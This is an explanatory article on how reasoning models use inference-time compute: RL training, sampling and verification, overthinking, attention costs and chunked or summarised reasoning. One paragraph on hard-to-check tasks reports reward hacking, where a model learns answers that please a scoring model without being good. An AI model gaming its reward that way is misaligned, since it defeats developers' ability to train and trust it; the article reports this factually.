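Suppose four of the 16 solutions are correct and get a reward of 1, while the others get 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct solution gets an advantage $A_i$ of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then makes the tokens of the correct solutions more likely and those of the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 solutions get the same reward, the model learns nothing from the problem, so the problems must not be too easy or too hard for the model.

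This model, R1-Zero, improved its accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. Although the reward didn't depend on length, its solutions also became much longer, presumably because longer solutions were more often correct. The model increasingly checked its own work and tried alternative approaches, and at one point it suddenly began using the word "wait" more often. After 8,200 steps, DeepSeek raised the maximum length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and length jumped.

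R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. DeepSeek first trained the final model, R1, on thousands of readable examples, and also added a reward for keeping to one language. This reward slightly reduced accuracy.

### Why written steps add computing power

A transformer's fixed number of layers limits how many operations it can carry out one after another, as in the earlier example of the shuffled cups. Writing intermediate tokens removes this limit, because each new token carries a result from the previous pass back into the first layer. A model with 60 layers that writes 1,000 tokens can apply up to 60,000 layers in sequence. To follow the cups, it can write down the new arrangement after every swap, so it handles only one swap at a time.

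*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) works out how much computational power chain of thought adds to a transformer for an input of *n* tokens.

| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in the class TC0, which probably excludes shuffles of five cups |
| About log *n* | At most problems that need very little memory, so little or nothing more |
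| About *n* | Any problem that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve, including the cups |
| A power of *n*, such as *n*² | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

The results in the last two rows rest on a construction in which a transformer simulates a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each token the transformer writes represents one step of the machine. To read a position on the tape, the transformer uses attention to look up what it last wrote there, so the chain of thought serves as the machine's memory.

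Merrill and Sabharwal assume an idealised form of attention, a slightly modified normalisation step and numerical precision that grows slowly with length. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) cites a similar result by Li and colleagues that needs only finite precision. Both results show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. The number of steps can also be impractical, since *n*² is 100 million for an input of 10,000 tokens.

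### What longer reasoning gains and costs

On the 2024 AIME, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt each, compared with 12% for GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model without this training. OpenAI also published a chart on which o1's accuracy rises in a roughly straight line as inference-time compute increases. The compute axis is logarithmic, so each step to the right multiplies the compute by the same factor. If *C* is the compute per problem, a straight line on such a chart means

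$$\text{accuracy}=a+b\log_{10}C$$

In *How well does RL scale*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord notes that raising accuracy on a benchmark from 20% to 80% commonly takes about 100 times as much inference-time compute. That makes *b* about 30 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute. If 20% accuracy costs $1 per problem, then 50% costs $10 and 80% costs $100. The first 30-point gain adds $9 per problem, and the second adds $90.

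Ord points out in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) that simply retrying a problem also gives nearly straight lines on such charts, so the o1 chart can't show that long reasoning is better than brute force, though he guesses it is. He also warns against comparing models at different levels of spending. When OpenAI presented o3, the most expensive version used over 1,000 times as much compute as the cheapest version of o1. It cost about $3,000 per puzzle, while an untrained person would solve one for $3. Ord would count a steeper line or a higher ceiling as real progress.

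Newer models let users choose how much reasoning to pay for. V4.1-Flash accepts an effort level *b* from 1 to 100. To teach it this, DeepSeek subtracted a penalty from the reward during reinforcement learning. For a solution with ℓ reasoning tokens, the penalty is, up to a cap,

$$k(b)\,\frac{\ell}{L_{\text{norm}}},\qquad k(b)=k_0\,e^{-(b-b_{\min})/\tau}$$

where $L_{\text{norm}}$ is a reference length, $k_0$ is the penalty rate at the lowest effort level, $b_{\min}$, and τ sets how quickly the rate falls. The training algorithm compares solutions only with others at the same effort level. The expected reward is highest if reasoning stops when another token would add less to the chance of success than it adds to the penalty. DeepSeek assumes that the benefit of each further token falls exponentially with length. The best length then rises in a straight line with the effort level, which makes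 the setting easy to use.

| Benchmark | Effort 25 | Effort 100 |
|---|---|---|
| MathArena Apex (very hard competition mathematics) | 25.3 | 65.6 |
| Average of eight reasoning benchmarks | 67.1 | 76.3 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 (software engineering) | 66.0 | 74.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 82.4 | 90.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 89.6 | 90.9 |

The higher setting used about 2.5 times as many tokens overall. On MathArena Apex, the average answer roughly tripled in length, from 29,100 to 86,100 tokens, and the score rose by 40 points. This is a much steeper gain than the rule of thumb of 30 points per tenfold increase in tokens. Scores hardly improved on GPQA, where the model was already near the top.

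Effort levels between 60 and 80 achieved most of the maximum accuracy with less than half the tokens. The last step to 100 made agents' runs 1.6 to 1.8 times as long for little gain. For agents, the benefit of more effort also depended on the scaffold, the program that gives the model its tools and instructions. When DeepSeek tried three scaffolds on two benchmarks, more effort always produced more tokens, but accuracy often stalled or dipped at intermediate settings.

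### Many attempts at one problem

If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If a model has a *p* = 2% chance of solving a problem on each of *k* = 100 independent attempts, the probability that at least one attempt is correct is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. A model that almost always fails on a single attempt can therefore produce a correct solution to most problems of this difficulty. The fraction of problems for which at least one attempt is correct is called coverage.

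Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured coverage, the share of problems solved by at least one attempt, with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. The small model Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of a set of competition programming problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, which consists of real software bugs, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 went from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, compared with 43% for the best single-attempt system at the time. But none of the eight Pythia models solved any of the programming problems, even with 10,000 attempts.

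Coverage grows more slowly on a whole benchmark than the formula suggests for a single problem. If every bug in SWE-bench Lite had a 15.9% chance of being solved, five attempts would solve 58% of them, but Brown and colleagues measured 29.6%. Some bugs are easy for the model and others nearly impossible, so extra attempts on the easy ones are wasted. Brown and colleagues found that coverage *c* often follows

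$$c\approx\exp\left(a\,k^{b}\right)$$

with *a* and *b* negative. Fitting this curve to the results for one and 250 attempts gives *a* = −1.84 and *b* = −0.21. The curve then predicts 27% for five attempts, close to the measured figure, and about 65% for 1,000. Quadrupling the attempts from 250 would thus gain about nine points.

Repeated attempts by a cheap model can cost less than one attempt by an expensive model. Running DeepSeek-Coder-V2 five times on each bug in the benchmark cost $10.80 in total, while running Claude 3.5 Sonnet once on each bug cost $51 and solved fewer of them (26.7%). But this comparison counts a bug as solved if any attempt passes the benchmark's tests, and a developer with a new bug may not have such tests.

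### Recognising the right answer

Extra attempts help little without a way to identify a correct one. Brown and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems. Going from 100 to 10,000 attempts per problem raised coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, from 82.9% to 98.4%. When they used voting or a scoring model to choose the final answer, accuracy rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

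Majority voting picks the most frequent final answer across many attempts. It works well when the correct answer is more common than any single wrong answer, even if most attempts are wrong. R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 77.9% to 86.7% with 16 votes per problem, and o1's rose from 74% to 83% with 64. But if the correct answer appears in 2% of attempts and one mistake appears in 10%, more votes make the mistake more likely to be picked.

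*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) notes that voting can therefore become less accurate as the number of votes grows. For example, on a test of yes-or-no questions, a model might be right 90% of the time on one half and 45% on the other. With one vote per question, its average accuracy is 67.5%. With three votes, the average rises to 69.9%, because accuracy on the easy half improves more than accuracy on the hard half declines. With enough votes, the model gets every easy question right and every hard question wrong, and the average falls to 50%.

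A verifier instead judges each attempt separately. For some tasks, a program can do this almost perfectly: a proof checker can test a formal proof, and unit tests can catch most faulty code. For other tasks, the verifier is usually another language model, which makes mistakes. Suppose 2 of 100 attempts are correct, and the verifier accepts 90% of correct attempts and 5% of wrong ones. On average it accepts 1.8 correct attempts and 4.9 wrong ones, so an accepted attempt has a 27% chance of being correct. Generating more attempts doesn't change this chance. If the verifier still accepted 90% of correct attempts but only 0.1% of wrong ones, the chance would rise to 95%.

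OpenAI's results at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest, show how much selecting among a model's attempts can matter. A version of o1 could submit 50 solutions per problem. It would have scored 156 points on average with random submissions, but scored 213 by choosing solutions with the contest's public tests, model-written tests and a learned scoring function. When OpenAI allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, the same model scored 362 without any selection, enough for a gold medal. In mathematics, choosing among 1,000 attempts with a scoring function raised o1's AIME score to 93%, ten points higher than taking the most common answer from 64 attempts. *FUSE* (2026) notes that researchers have called this kind of selection a major factor in AI's gold-level results at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

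Model-based verifiers have improved since, partly by using more compute. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that they select solutions better when they use finer scores, repeat evaluations and score separate criteria. Finer scores avoid ties, and averaging repeated evaluations reduces random error. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* cites fitted formulas for dividing compute $C$ between writing solutions and checking them. In these formulas, the best number of solutions grows as $C^{0.57}$ and the best number of checks as $C^{0.39}$, so with 100 times as much compute, the best split has about 14 times as many solutions and 6 times as many checks.

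Choosing among several long agent runs is still difficult. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* examined 180 runs on Terminal-Bench 2.1, five for each of 36 tasks on which some runs had succeeded and others had failed. The LLM-as-a-Verifier method, using GPT-5.6 Luna, gave competing runs similar scores, with a median gap of 0.049 and a gap below 0.02 on 14 tasks. *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) concludes that its agents could gain more from better selection than from better attempts.

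When a model answers a question several times, weighting each answer by the model's reported confidence can make the final answer more accurate. *FineVerify* (2026) tested two models on questions that require long web searches, with four attempts per question. Counting each attempt equally gave average accuracies of 60.1% and 73.1%, and weighting by confidence raised these to 65.6% and 75.0%. FineVerify's own method, which has the model verify its answers in finer detail, did best for both models.

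### Agents that divide the work

Parallel agents can also work on different parts of one task. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* gives the example of Claude Research, whose team of agents uses 3.75 times as many tokens as a single agent and 15 times as many as an ordinary chat. Each agent has its own context, so the team can use more tokens than one model could handle well in one context.

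DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash to work in such teams. A lead agent creates teammates and gives them tasks. The agents edit the same files and exchange messages, and the lead agent reviews and tests the result. The training reward included a bonus for collaboration and a penalty for the time the longest chain of dependent steps would take.

| Time limit | Benchmark | One agent | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
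| 1 hour | ProgramBench | 12.8 | 13.6 |
| 8 hours | ProgramBench | 20.4 | 30.0 |
| 1 hour | FrontierSWE v2 | 10.5 | 13.5 |
| 20 hours | FrontierSWE v2 | 28.2 | 32.9 |

The teams did better than single agents at every time limit, but DeepSeek gave both the same amount of time rather than the same number of tokens. It also compared the best team setups it had seen with the best single agents, and it calls the results preliminary. The results show that a team can finish more work before a deadline, but they don't show that it uses compute more efficiently.

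### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks on which models do worse when they reason for longer. In one task, the model reads that it has an apple and an orange, then some irrelevant mathematics or code, and has to say how many fruits it has. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little reasoning. When the researchers asked for longer reasoning, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% with mathematical distractors and about 80% with code. Its written reasoning suggests this happened because it kept trying to use everything in the prompt, so it sometimes considered the simple answer and then returned to the distractors.

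OpenAI's o3 mostly ignored the distractors but did badly when a trivial question resembled a famous paradox. Adding distractors to such questions improved its accuracy, probably by making the paradox harder to recognise. Longer reasoning also led some models to shift from sensible predictors to misleading ones when predicting students' grades, though a few worked examples in the prompt largely fixed this.

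The largest drop in the study was DeepSeek R1's fall from 70% to 30% on the fruit question with five distractors. It is harder to interpret because Gema and colleagues did not set the length of the model's reasoning. They sampled five answers to each question and compared the shortest with the longest. R1 may have written more because it was already going wrong, and its accuracy did not drop this way when the researchers set the amount of reasoning. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) also reports lower accuracy for longer answers, but this result is hard to interpret for a similar reason, since the paper notes that models write more on harder problems.

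A better test is to stop the same chain of thought at different points and ask for an answer each time. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) did this with six models. Between 41% and 74% of the reasoning was redundant by its measure, and accuracy at the end was 5.6 to 13.4 points below its peak. The peak is known only in hindsight, and the highest of many noisy measurements tends to be too high, so a real system could recover less than this by stopping early. Most later steps left accuracy unchanged. The best stopping point also varied between attempts at the same question, so a fixed limit would stop some attempts too early and others too late.

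*Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) separates reasoning that only wastes tokens from reasoning that turns a correct answer into a wrong one. Models commonly waste tokens on easy questions. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites cases where reasoning models wrote tens or even hundreds of times as much as ordinary models on trivial problems, for little gain. When reasoning makes a correct answer wrong, the cause is often that the model checked its answer badly. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) describes models that find the correct answer, doubt it and then follow a longer, mistaken line of reasoning.

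Better training can reduce both problems. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) found that an audio model did much worse when it reasoned for longer before training, and that longer reasoning still brought no clear benefit after ordinary reinforcement learning. When training rewarded the quality of the reasoning as well as the answer, accuracy rose with length to a peak of 76.5%. Adding a penalty for overthinking raised the peak to 77.1%, with chains of only 35 to 40 tokens. Results from such short chains are weak evidence about reasoning that runs to tens of thousands of tokens.

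DeepSeek's results are more relevant to long reasoning. V4.1-Flash's scores did not fall on any of DeepSeek's eight reasoning benchmarks as the model's effort increased from 25 to 100. But Gema and colleagues also found no decline on standard arithmetic benchmarks. They found declines on tasks meant to expose failures, such as questions with misleading material and logic puzzles with many linked clues. V4.1-Flash's scores therefore show that long reasoning works well on ordinary exam problems. Its uneven results as an agent suggest that the benefit is less reliable in messier settings.

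### Tasks that are hard to check

Reinforcement learning needs a reward for correct answers, and repeated sampling needs a way to select them, so both methods work best when answers are easy to check. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) predicts the largest gains on tasks with objectively verifiable solutions and tasks that take people a long time or require methodical reasoning. A user can apply 1,000 times the usual compute to a deep mathematics problem and no extra compute to a question that calls for intuition.

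Early results fit this pattern. In OpenAI's tests, human judges strongly preferred o1-preview, an early version of o1, to GPT-4o for data analysis, programming and mathematics, but not for some tasks that mainly involve language.

Developers can train a model on open-ended tasks by using a second model to score its answers, but the first model may learn to give answers that score well without being good, which is called reward hacking. DeepSeek saw this happen in large-scale reinforcement learning, so it didn't use scoring models to reward R1's reasoning. It did use them for helpfulness and safety, where it had no simple rule to apply, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training against those scores risked more reward hacking.

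More reasoning also can't easily supply facts that a model never learned. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that with a larger token budget, the smaller V4-Flash performed comparably to V4-Pro on reasoning tasks but still scored lower on knowledge tests.

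## What long reasoning demands of attention, and ways to avoid long contexts

Reasoning tokens stay in the context, so each one adds to the compute needed for every later one. Under full attention, one long chain of thought takes much more compute than several short ones with the same total length. More efficient attention reduces this difference. Developers can also leave attention unchanged and stop the context from growing, for example by having the model summarise its work and continue from the summary.

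### One long chain or ten short ones

Under full attention, writing *T* tokens after a short prompt takes about $T^2/2$ comparisons per head in each layer. For one chain of 100,000 tokens and ten chains of 10,000, this gives

$$\frac{100{,}000^2}{2}=5\text{ billion},\qquad 10\times\frac{10{,}000^2}{2}=500\text{ million}$$

The single chain needs ten times as many comparisons for the same number of tokens. The difference in total compute is smaller, because multiplying by the weights takes the same amount of compute either way. The table applies the earlier formulas to MiniMax's test model, with the compute used by the weights set to 1.

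| | One chain of 100,000 | Ten chains of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Full attention | 5.6 | 0.6 |
| Total with full attention | 6.6 | 1.6 |
| Sparse attention | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Total with sparse attention | 1.4 | 1.2 |

The long chain takes about four times as much compute as the ten short ones with full attention, but only about 13% more with sparse attention. The difference in memory traffic remains larger because the sparse-attention indexer reads a key for every earlier token. The long chain still reads about three times as much of the cache as the short ones, compared with ten times under full attention.

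A long prompt also reduces the share of comparisons saved by splitting the reasoning. If every chain starts from a 100,000-token codebase, comparisons with the codebase add 10 billion to both totals, bringing them to 15 billion and 10.5 billion. Splitting then saves less than a third of the comparisons.

Full attention thus favours many short attempts, even on problems where each step depends on the last and a longer chain would work better.

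### Why DeepSeek and MiniMax wanted cheaper attention

DeepSeek designed V4 partly because it saw the quadratic growth of attention's computation with context length as a limit on longer reasoning. *DeepSeek-V4* adds that the efficiency gains also make long agent tasks more feasible. Five months later, DeepSeek reported in its V4.1-Flash paper that storing and moving the cache had become the more prominent problem, especially for long-running agents, because sparse attention had already greatly reduced the computation.

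MiniMax had made the argument about reasoning a year earlier in *MiniMax-M1* (2025), which presents the company's linear hybrid as a way to do long reasoning with less computation. By MiniMax's calculation, M1 needs less than half as many operations as DeepSeek-R1 to generate 64,000 tokens, and about a quarter as many to generate 100,000. These figures are theoretical, and the two models also differ in other ways, so attention doesn't explain the whole difference.

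MiniMax first trained M1 to write up to 40,000 tokens, then raised the limit to 80,000 in steps of 8,000. The 80,000-token version scored modestly higher on most reasoning tests, rising from 83.3 to 86.0 on the 2024 AIME, from 62.3 to 65.0 on LiveCodeBench (competition programming) and from 80.1 to 86.8 on ZebraLogic (logic puzzles). It had also trained for longer and on harder problems, so the higher limit alone may not account for these gains. Its scores fell on some other tasks, for example from 67.8 to 63.5 on a simulated retail customer-service test.

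An updated DeepSeek-R1 did better than M1 in mathematics, scoring 91.4 on the 2024 AIME. It used full attention, which takes more compute than M1's attention, and had a limit of 64,000 tokens.

### The same cost in reinforcement learning

A reasoning model learns from its own attempts, so long chains increase the compute needed for training too. In *The Markovian Thinker*, Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025) generated 1,024 solutions for each training step, eight for each of 128 problems. A chip's memory can hold only a limited number of cached tokens. If the chains become twice as long, only half as many fit at once, so the chip produces about half as many tokens per second. It also has to produce twice as many tokens, so generating the solutions takes about four times as long. The compute for the pass that updates the weights also grows quadratically with chain length, because the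 pass computes attention over each whole chain.

Aghajohari and colleagues estimate that training a model with only 1.5 billion weights on reasoning chains averaging 96,000 tokens would take one H100 chip 27 months.

Limiting the length of reasoning chains during training can save money, but the model may learn less. In *M1*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a Mamba hybrid with 3 billion weights (unrelated to MiniMax's M1). Its accuracy on the 2025 AIME was below 7.5% when training solutions were limited to 4,096 tokens, and 22.5% when the limit was about 24,000.

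MiniMax reports that generating attempts is often the main bottleneck in reinforcement learning, and that M1's attention made this cheaper. The full run took three weeks on 512 H800 chips, at a rental cost of about $535,000. But long outputs caused problems that cheaper attention couldn't solve:

- **Mismatched probabilities.** The programs for generating and training gave the same token different probabilities, which stopped the reward from rising. MiniMax traced the error mainly to the model's output layer and fixed it by using 32-bit numbers there.
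- **Garbled endings.** Wrong solutions grew longer faster than correct ones and reached the length limit first. Most of the training signal near the limit was therefore negative, and the ends of long outputs became incoherent. MiniMax rebalanced the training loss and limited the size of the updates.
- **Repetition.** Some outputs got stuck in loops. MiniMax stopped any output in which 3,000 tokens in a row each had a probability above 99%.

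The first problem did not appear in MiniMax's smaller models with full attention, but the other two could affect any model that learns to write very long answers.

### Does cheaper attention buy better answers?

To find out whether the savings improve results, researchers need to compare models at the same inference budget, not at the same number of tokens. Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Kinetics*, did this with a cost formula that includes memory traffic. For one chain of *L* tokens after a short prompt, the cost is roughly

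$$C\approx 2PL+(r+I)\,D\,L^2$$

Here *P* is the number of active weights, *D* the size of the cache per token, and *r* the number of query heads that share a key-value head. *I* is the number of operations the chip can perform in the time it takes to fetch one unit of cache. The formula leaves out fetching the weights, because each fetch serves many users.

The squared term makes small models less efficient than their size suggests. Qwen3-0.6B takes up 1.2 GB but needs 3.5 GB of cache for 32,000 tokens. Qwen3-32B has more than 50 times as many weights but needs only 8 GB of cache. If we count only the weights' operations, a model with 4 billion weights can write 24,000 tokens with the resources a model with 14 billion needs to write 8,000. When the squared term dominates, the smaller model can write only about 9,000. Sadhukhan and colleagues conclude that, among the Qwen3 models, it is better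 to move up to 14 billion weights before lengthening the reasoning.

If each token attends to only *B* earlier tokens, the squared term becomes proportional to *LB*, and small models become competitive again. On the 2024 AIME, sparse attention raised the share of problems solved by up to 60 points at low budgets and about 5 points at high budgets. These figures are upper limits for two reasons. The method picks the tokens with the highest attention weights, which a real system can't know without computing full attention. Sadhukhan and colleagues also chose the best settings for each problem in hindsight.

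They also tested a practical version, which scores blocks by their average key, as MoBA does. It gained up to 45 points at low budgets and matched the accuracy of full attention with as little as 1/8.6 of the resources. The low-budget gains are large partly because a model with full attention runs out of budget before it can finish its reasoning. The high-budget gains are better evidence of whether sparse attention makes a model better at hard problems, but 5 points on the AIME is only one or two problems out of 30.

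*Inference-Time Hyper-Scaling with KV Cache Compression* (Łańcucki, Staniszewski and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that deletes tokens from the cache instead. The method, Dynamic Memory Sparsification, trains each key-value head to mark tokens it will no longer need. The head waits another 256 tokens before deleting a marked token, so the model has time to pass on that token's information. When the researchers had the heads decide at the moment of deletion instead, accuracy fell quickly.

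They applied the method to three reasoning models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights, which DeepSeek made by training Qwen models on R1's solutions. The table shows the average gain, in percentage points, when the original and compressed models could read the same total number of cache entries.

| Benchmark | Average of three models | 32-billion-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 11.5 | 9.1 |
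| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 5.5 | 7.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 8.3 | 9.6 |

The compressed models had room for longer chains or more of them. At the same number of tokens, compressing the cache fourfold mostly preserved accuracy, but compressing it eightfold lowered it by about 3.5 points. So compression can make each chain slightly worse and still improve the final answer. The LiveCodeBench scores count a problem as solved if any attempt passes the tests, which favours a method that allows more attempts.

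Wang and colleagues' Mamba hybrid made a similar trade. It keeps full attention in 6 of its 28 layers and generates about twice as many tokens per second as DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-weight reasoning model. With one attempt per problem, it scored 23.0% on the 2024 AIME, against 28.9% for DeepSeek's model. When both models had the same generation time on the 2025 AIME, the hybrid did better at four of the five chain lengths tested. Its lower accuracy per attempt may not come from the architecture, because it trained on fewer than 50 billion tokens, while DeepSeek's model was built on one trained on over a trillion tokens of mathematics.

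In *The Sparse Frontier*, Nawrot, Li and colleagues (2025) found a related pattern when they tested six training-free sparse attention methods on texts of 16,000 to 128,000 tokens. With the same compute, larger models with sparse attention did better than smaller models with full attention. On longer texts, models could also read a smaller fraction of the tokens without doing much worse. But the tasks mostly required finding and combining information in a given text, so the results don't show whether the same methods preserve a long chain of reasoning.

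### Where sparsity damages long reasoning

Zhou and colleagues tested this directly on a Qwen3 reasoning model with 30 billion weights. The problems had fewer than 300 tokens, so nearly all of the context was the model's own reasoning.

| Method | AIME 2025 | MMLU-Pro, mathematics | MMLU-Pro, chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 86.7 | 93.6 | 88.0 |
| Quest, no training | 46.7 | 93.2 | 84.4 |
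| SnapKV, no training | 46.7 | 90.0 | 76.3 |
| RTPurbo | 86.7 | 93.6 | 87.8 |
| RTPurbo, fixed 4,096 tokens per query | 80.0 | 71.6 | 51.4 |

Quest hardly changed the model's MMLU-Pro mathematics score but cut its AIME score by almost half, so testing on MMLU-Pro mathematics alone would have missed the damage. MMLU-Pro answers averaged about 10,000 tokens, while AIME answers were as long as 32,000.

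One explanation is that small errors add up. Suppose sparse attention causes a fatal mistake once in every 50,000 tokens. A chain of 10,000 tokens then has an 82% chance of avoiding one, but a chain of 32,000 has a 53% chance. Models can notice and correct some mistakes, so real chains should fail less often than this. AIME problems are also harder, which may leave less room for error.

Answer length doesn't explain the last row, where the fixed budget lowered scores far more on MMLU-Pro than on the AIME, even though MMLU-Pro answers are shorter. The budget hardly changed the scores for biology and physics either, so the problem may be specific to some of the tests.

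Models trained with sparse attention seem to avoid most of this damage. V4.1-Flash, for example, gained 40 points on MathArena Apex from longer reasoning. Quest may also be worthwhile when it reduces cache reads per token enough. Łańcucki and colleagues found that it often beat full attention at the same number of cache reads, though on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 the loss in accuracy cancelled nearly all of the gain.

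### Reasoning in fixed-size chunks

Aghajohari and colleagues avoid long contexts without changing attention. With their method, Delethink, a model reasons for about 8,000 tokens, then starts a new context with only the original question, the first 100 tokens of its reasoning, which may contain a plan, and the last 4,000 tokens. It writes another 4,000 tokens, and the process repeats until it answers or reaches a limit. They call this Markovian thinking, after the mathematical term for a process whose future depends only on its present state.

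With chunks of *C* tokens, of which *m* carry over, a chain of *T* tokens needs

$$\frac{T-C}{C-m}+1$$

chunks, each with about $C^2/2$ comparisons per head. The table uses *C* = 8,000 and *m* = 4,000 and ignores the short question.

| Length of reasoning | Comparisons, one chain | Comparisons, in chunks | Tokens processed in chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24,000 | 288 million | 160 million | 40,000 |
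| 96,000 | 4.6 billion | 0.7 billion | 184,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 500 billion | 8 billion | 1,992,000 |

The number of comparisons now grows in proportion to the length. But the model must reprocess the carried-over text at the start of every chunk, which nearly doubles the computation done with the weights. Aghajohari and colleagues found that Delethink can therefore be slower below about 32,000 tokens for their 1.5-billion-weight model. At a million tokens, it needs 17 times fewer operations in total. They estimate that it cuts the compute for training on chains averaging 96,000 tokens from 27 H100-months to 7.

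They trained the model with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, with a limit of 24,000 reasoning tokens. Delethink matched or slightly beat ordinary training with the same limit on three mathematics contests. When they let both models reason for up to 128,000 tokens, only the Delethink model kept improving. This comparison favours Delethink, because the other model had never trained on contexts that long, while the Delethink model's context was still limited to 8,000 tokens. Further training with a limit of 96,000 reasoning tokens brought the Delethink model to 49% on the 2024 AIME, with solutions averaging 36,000 tokens.

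Larger models can reason this way to some extent without being trained to. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B and a Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights came close to their usual accuracy with chunks of 16,000 tokens, but not with chunks of 8,000. They did about as well as usual on 7 × 7 crosswords but worse on 14 × 14 ones, where they had to remember words they had already found.

The 4,000 carried-over tokens can hold at most about 62,000 bits, by the same calculation as for copying random strings, and far fewer if they are readable text. Delethink can run for any number of steps, but only on problems whose intermediate results fit in that space. A 14 × 14 crossword has 196 squares, so a filled-in grid would fit easily. The models probably failed because they hadn't learned to copy the grid forward before the earlier text was deleted, and training might fix this. Training couldn't help with a proof that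 needs hundreds of earlier results word for word, because they wouldn't fit.

### Summaries and notes

A model can also write a summary and continue from that, instead of carrying over the most recent text. InftyThink, a method from 2025, uses prepared examples to train models to do this. Delethink only rewards the final answer, so the model has to learn what to write before each cut. A summary can keep an important result from much earlier, but only if the model recognises its importance when it writes the summary. A model with the whole text in its context can return to a detail that seemed irrelevant at first.

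For agents, summarising can save money even if attention takes little compute, because the provider charges for the whole context at every step. At Kimi K3's prices, rereading a cached history of 500,000 tokens costs $0.15 per step. With a summary of 20,000 tokens, the first step costs $0.06, because the summary isn't in the cache yet, and each later step costs $0.006. Over 100 steps, the summary costs about $0.65 to read, compared with $15 for the full history. These totals exclude the cost of writing the summary and of anything the agent adds later. Frequent summaries would save less, since the provider charges the full price for the new text each time.

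An agent can also keep notes in files and read them when needed. Files have no fixed size limit, so they avoid the main weakness of both chunks and summaries. The agent can save its full history and search it later, but it has to realise that it has forgotten something and search with the right words, whereas attention searches the context automatically for every token.

### Recursive calls and sub-agents

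A recursive language model keeps a long input outside its context, as a variable in a program. The model writes code to search the text or split it up, and calls itself or a smaller model on the parts. If it splits a million tokens into 100 parts of 10,000, reading all the parts separately takes 100 × 50 million = 5 billion comparisons per head, while reading the whole text at once with full attention takes 500 billion.

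This works well if the model can process each part separately, for example to count the complaints in a set of customer emails. It works badly if any part might have to be compared with any other, as in a search for two contradictory statements. There are 4,950 pairs of parts, and reading each pair together takes

$$4{,}950\times\frac{20{,}000^2}{2}\approx 990\text{ billion}$$

comparisons, about twice as many as full attention over the whole text. The weights would also have to process 99 million tokens instead of one million. A model could first extract the main claims from each part and compare only those, but it would then miss any contradiction that depends on a detail it left out. This is the same kind of task for which researchers proved that, under their assumptions, no architecture can avoid nearly quadratic work.

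Sub-agents divide work in a similar way, with a lead agent that sees only their reports. They don't always reduce the computation. Claude Research's teams, for example, use 3.75 times as many tokens as a single agent. If *k* agents share these tokens equally and each keeps its own share in context, their attention work relative to that of a single agent is

$$k\left(\frac{3.75}{k}\right)^2\approx\frac{14}{k}$$

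Under full attention, the team needs at least 15 agents to make fewer comparisons than a single agent, and it does 3.75 times as much computation with the weights regardless of the team's size. The team can still be worthwhile because its agents work at the same time and each has a short context, where models tend to be more accurate. But if a sub-agent leaves something out of its report, the lead agent may not know it is missing.

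## Trading training compute for inference compute

A developer pays for training once but pays for inference every time the model answers a question. If longer reasoning or repeated attempts can make up for less training, the developer can choose how much to spend on each. The best choice depends on how much inference it takes to replace a given amount of training, and on how many questions the model will answer.

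### Estimates of the exchange rate

The research group Epoch AI estimated this exchange rate a year before OpenAI announced o1. Its report *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) covers techniques that reduce one kind of compute by using more of the other, with performance unchanged. The table shows how far each technique could go before the exchange rate became worse than 6 to 1.

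| Technique | Range in training compute | Range in inference compute |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the balance of model size and data | 16× | 5× |
| Tree search in a board game | 40× | 40× |
| Pruning | about 10× | about 10× |
| Repeated sampling, answers cheap to check | 1,000× | 1,000,000× |
| Repeated sampling, answers expensive to check | 10× | 28× |

Pruning removes the least important weights and trains the rest again, so it can only save inference. Repeated sampling can only save training.

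Villalobos and Atkinson expected 10 to 100 times as much inference compute to replace about a tenfold increase in training compute for most language tasks, excluding those that need particular facts. They expected a better rate for step-by-step reasoning, where 100 to 1,000 times as much inference might replace a hundredfold increase in training. Combining techniques helps less than the separate figures suggest, because techniques that work in similar ways interfere with each other.

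Sometimes inference compute can also stop being a substitute for training compute. In the board game Hex, search and training could replace each other over a wide range at ordinary levels of play. This range shrank to nothing as play approached perfection, because a larger network still needed enough search to play that well.

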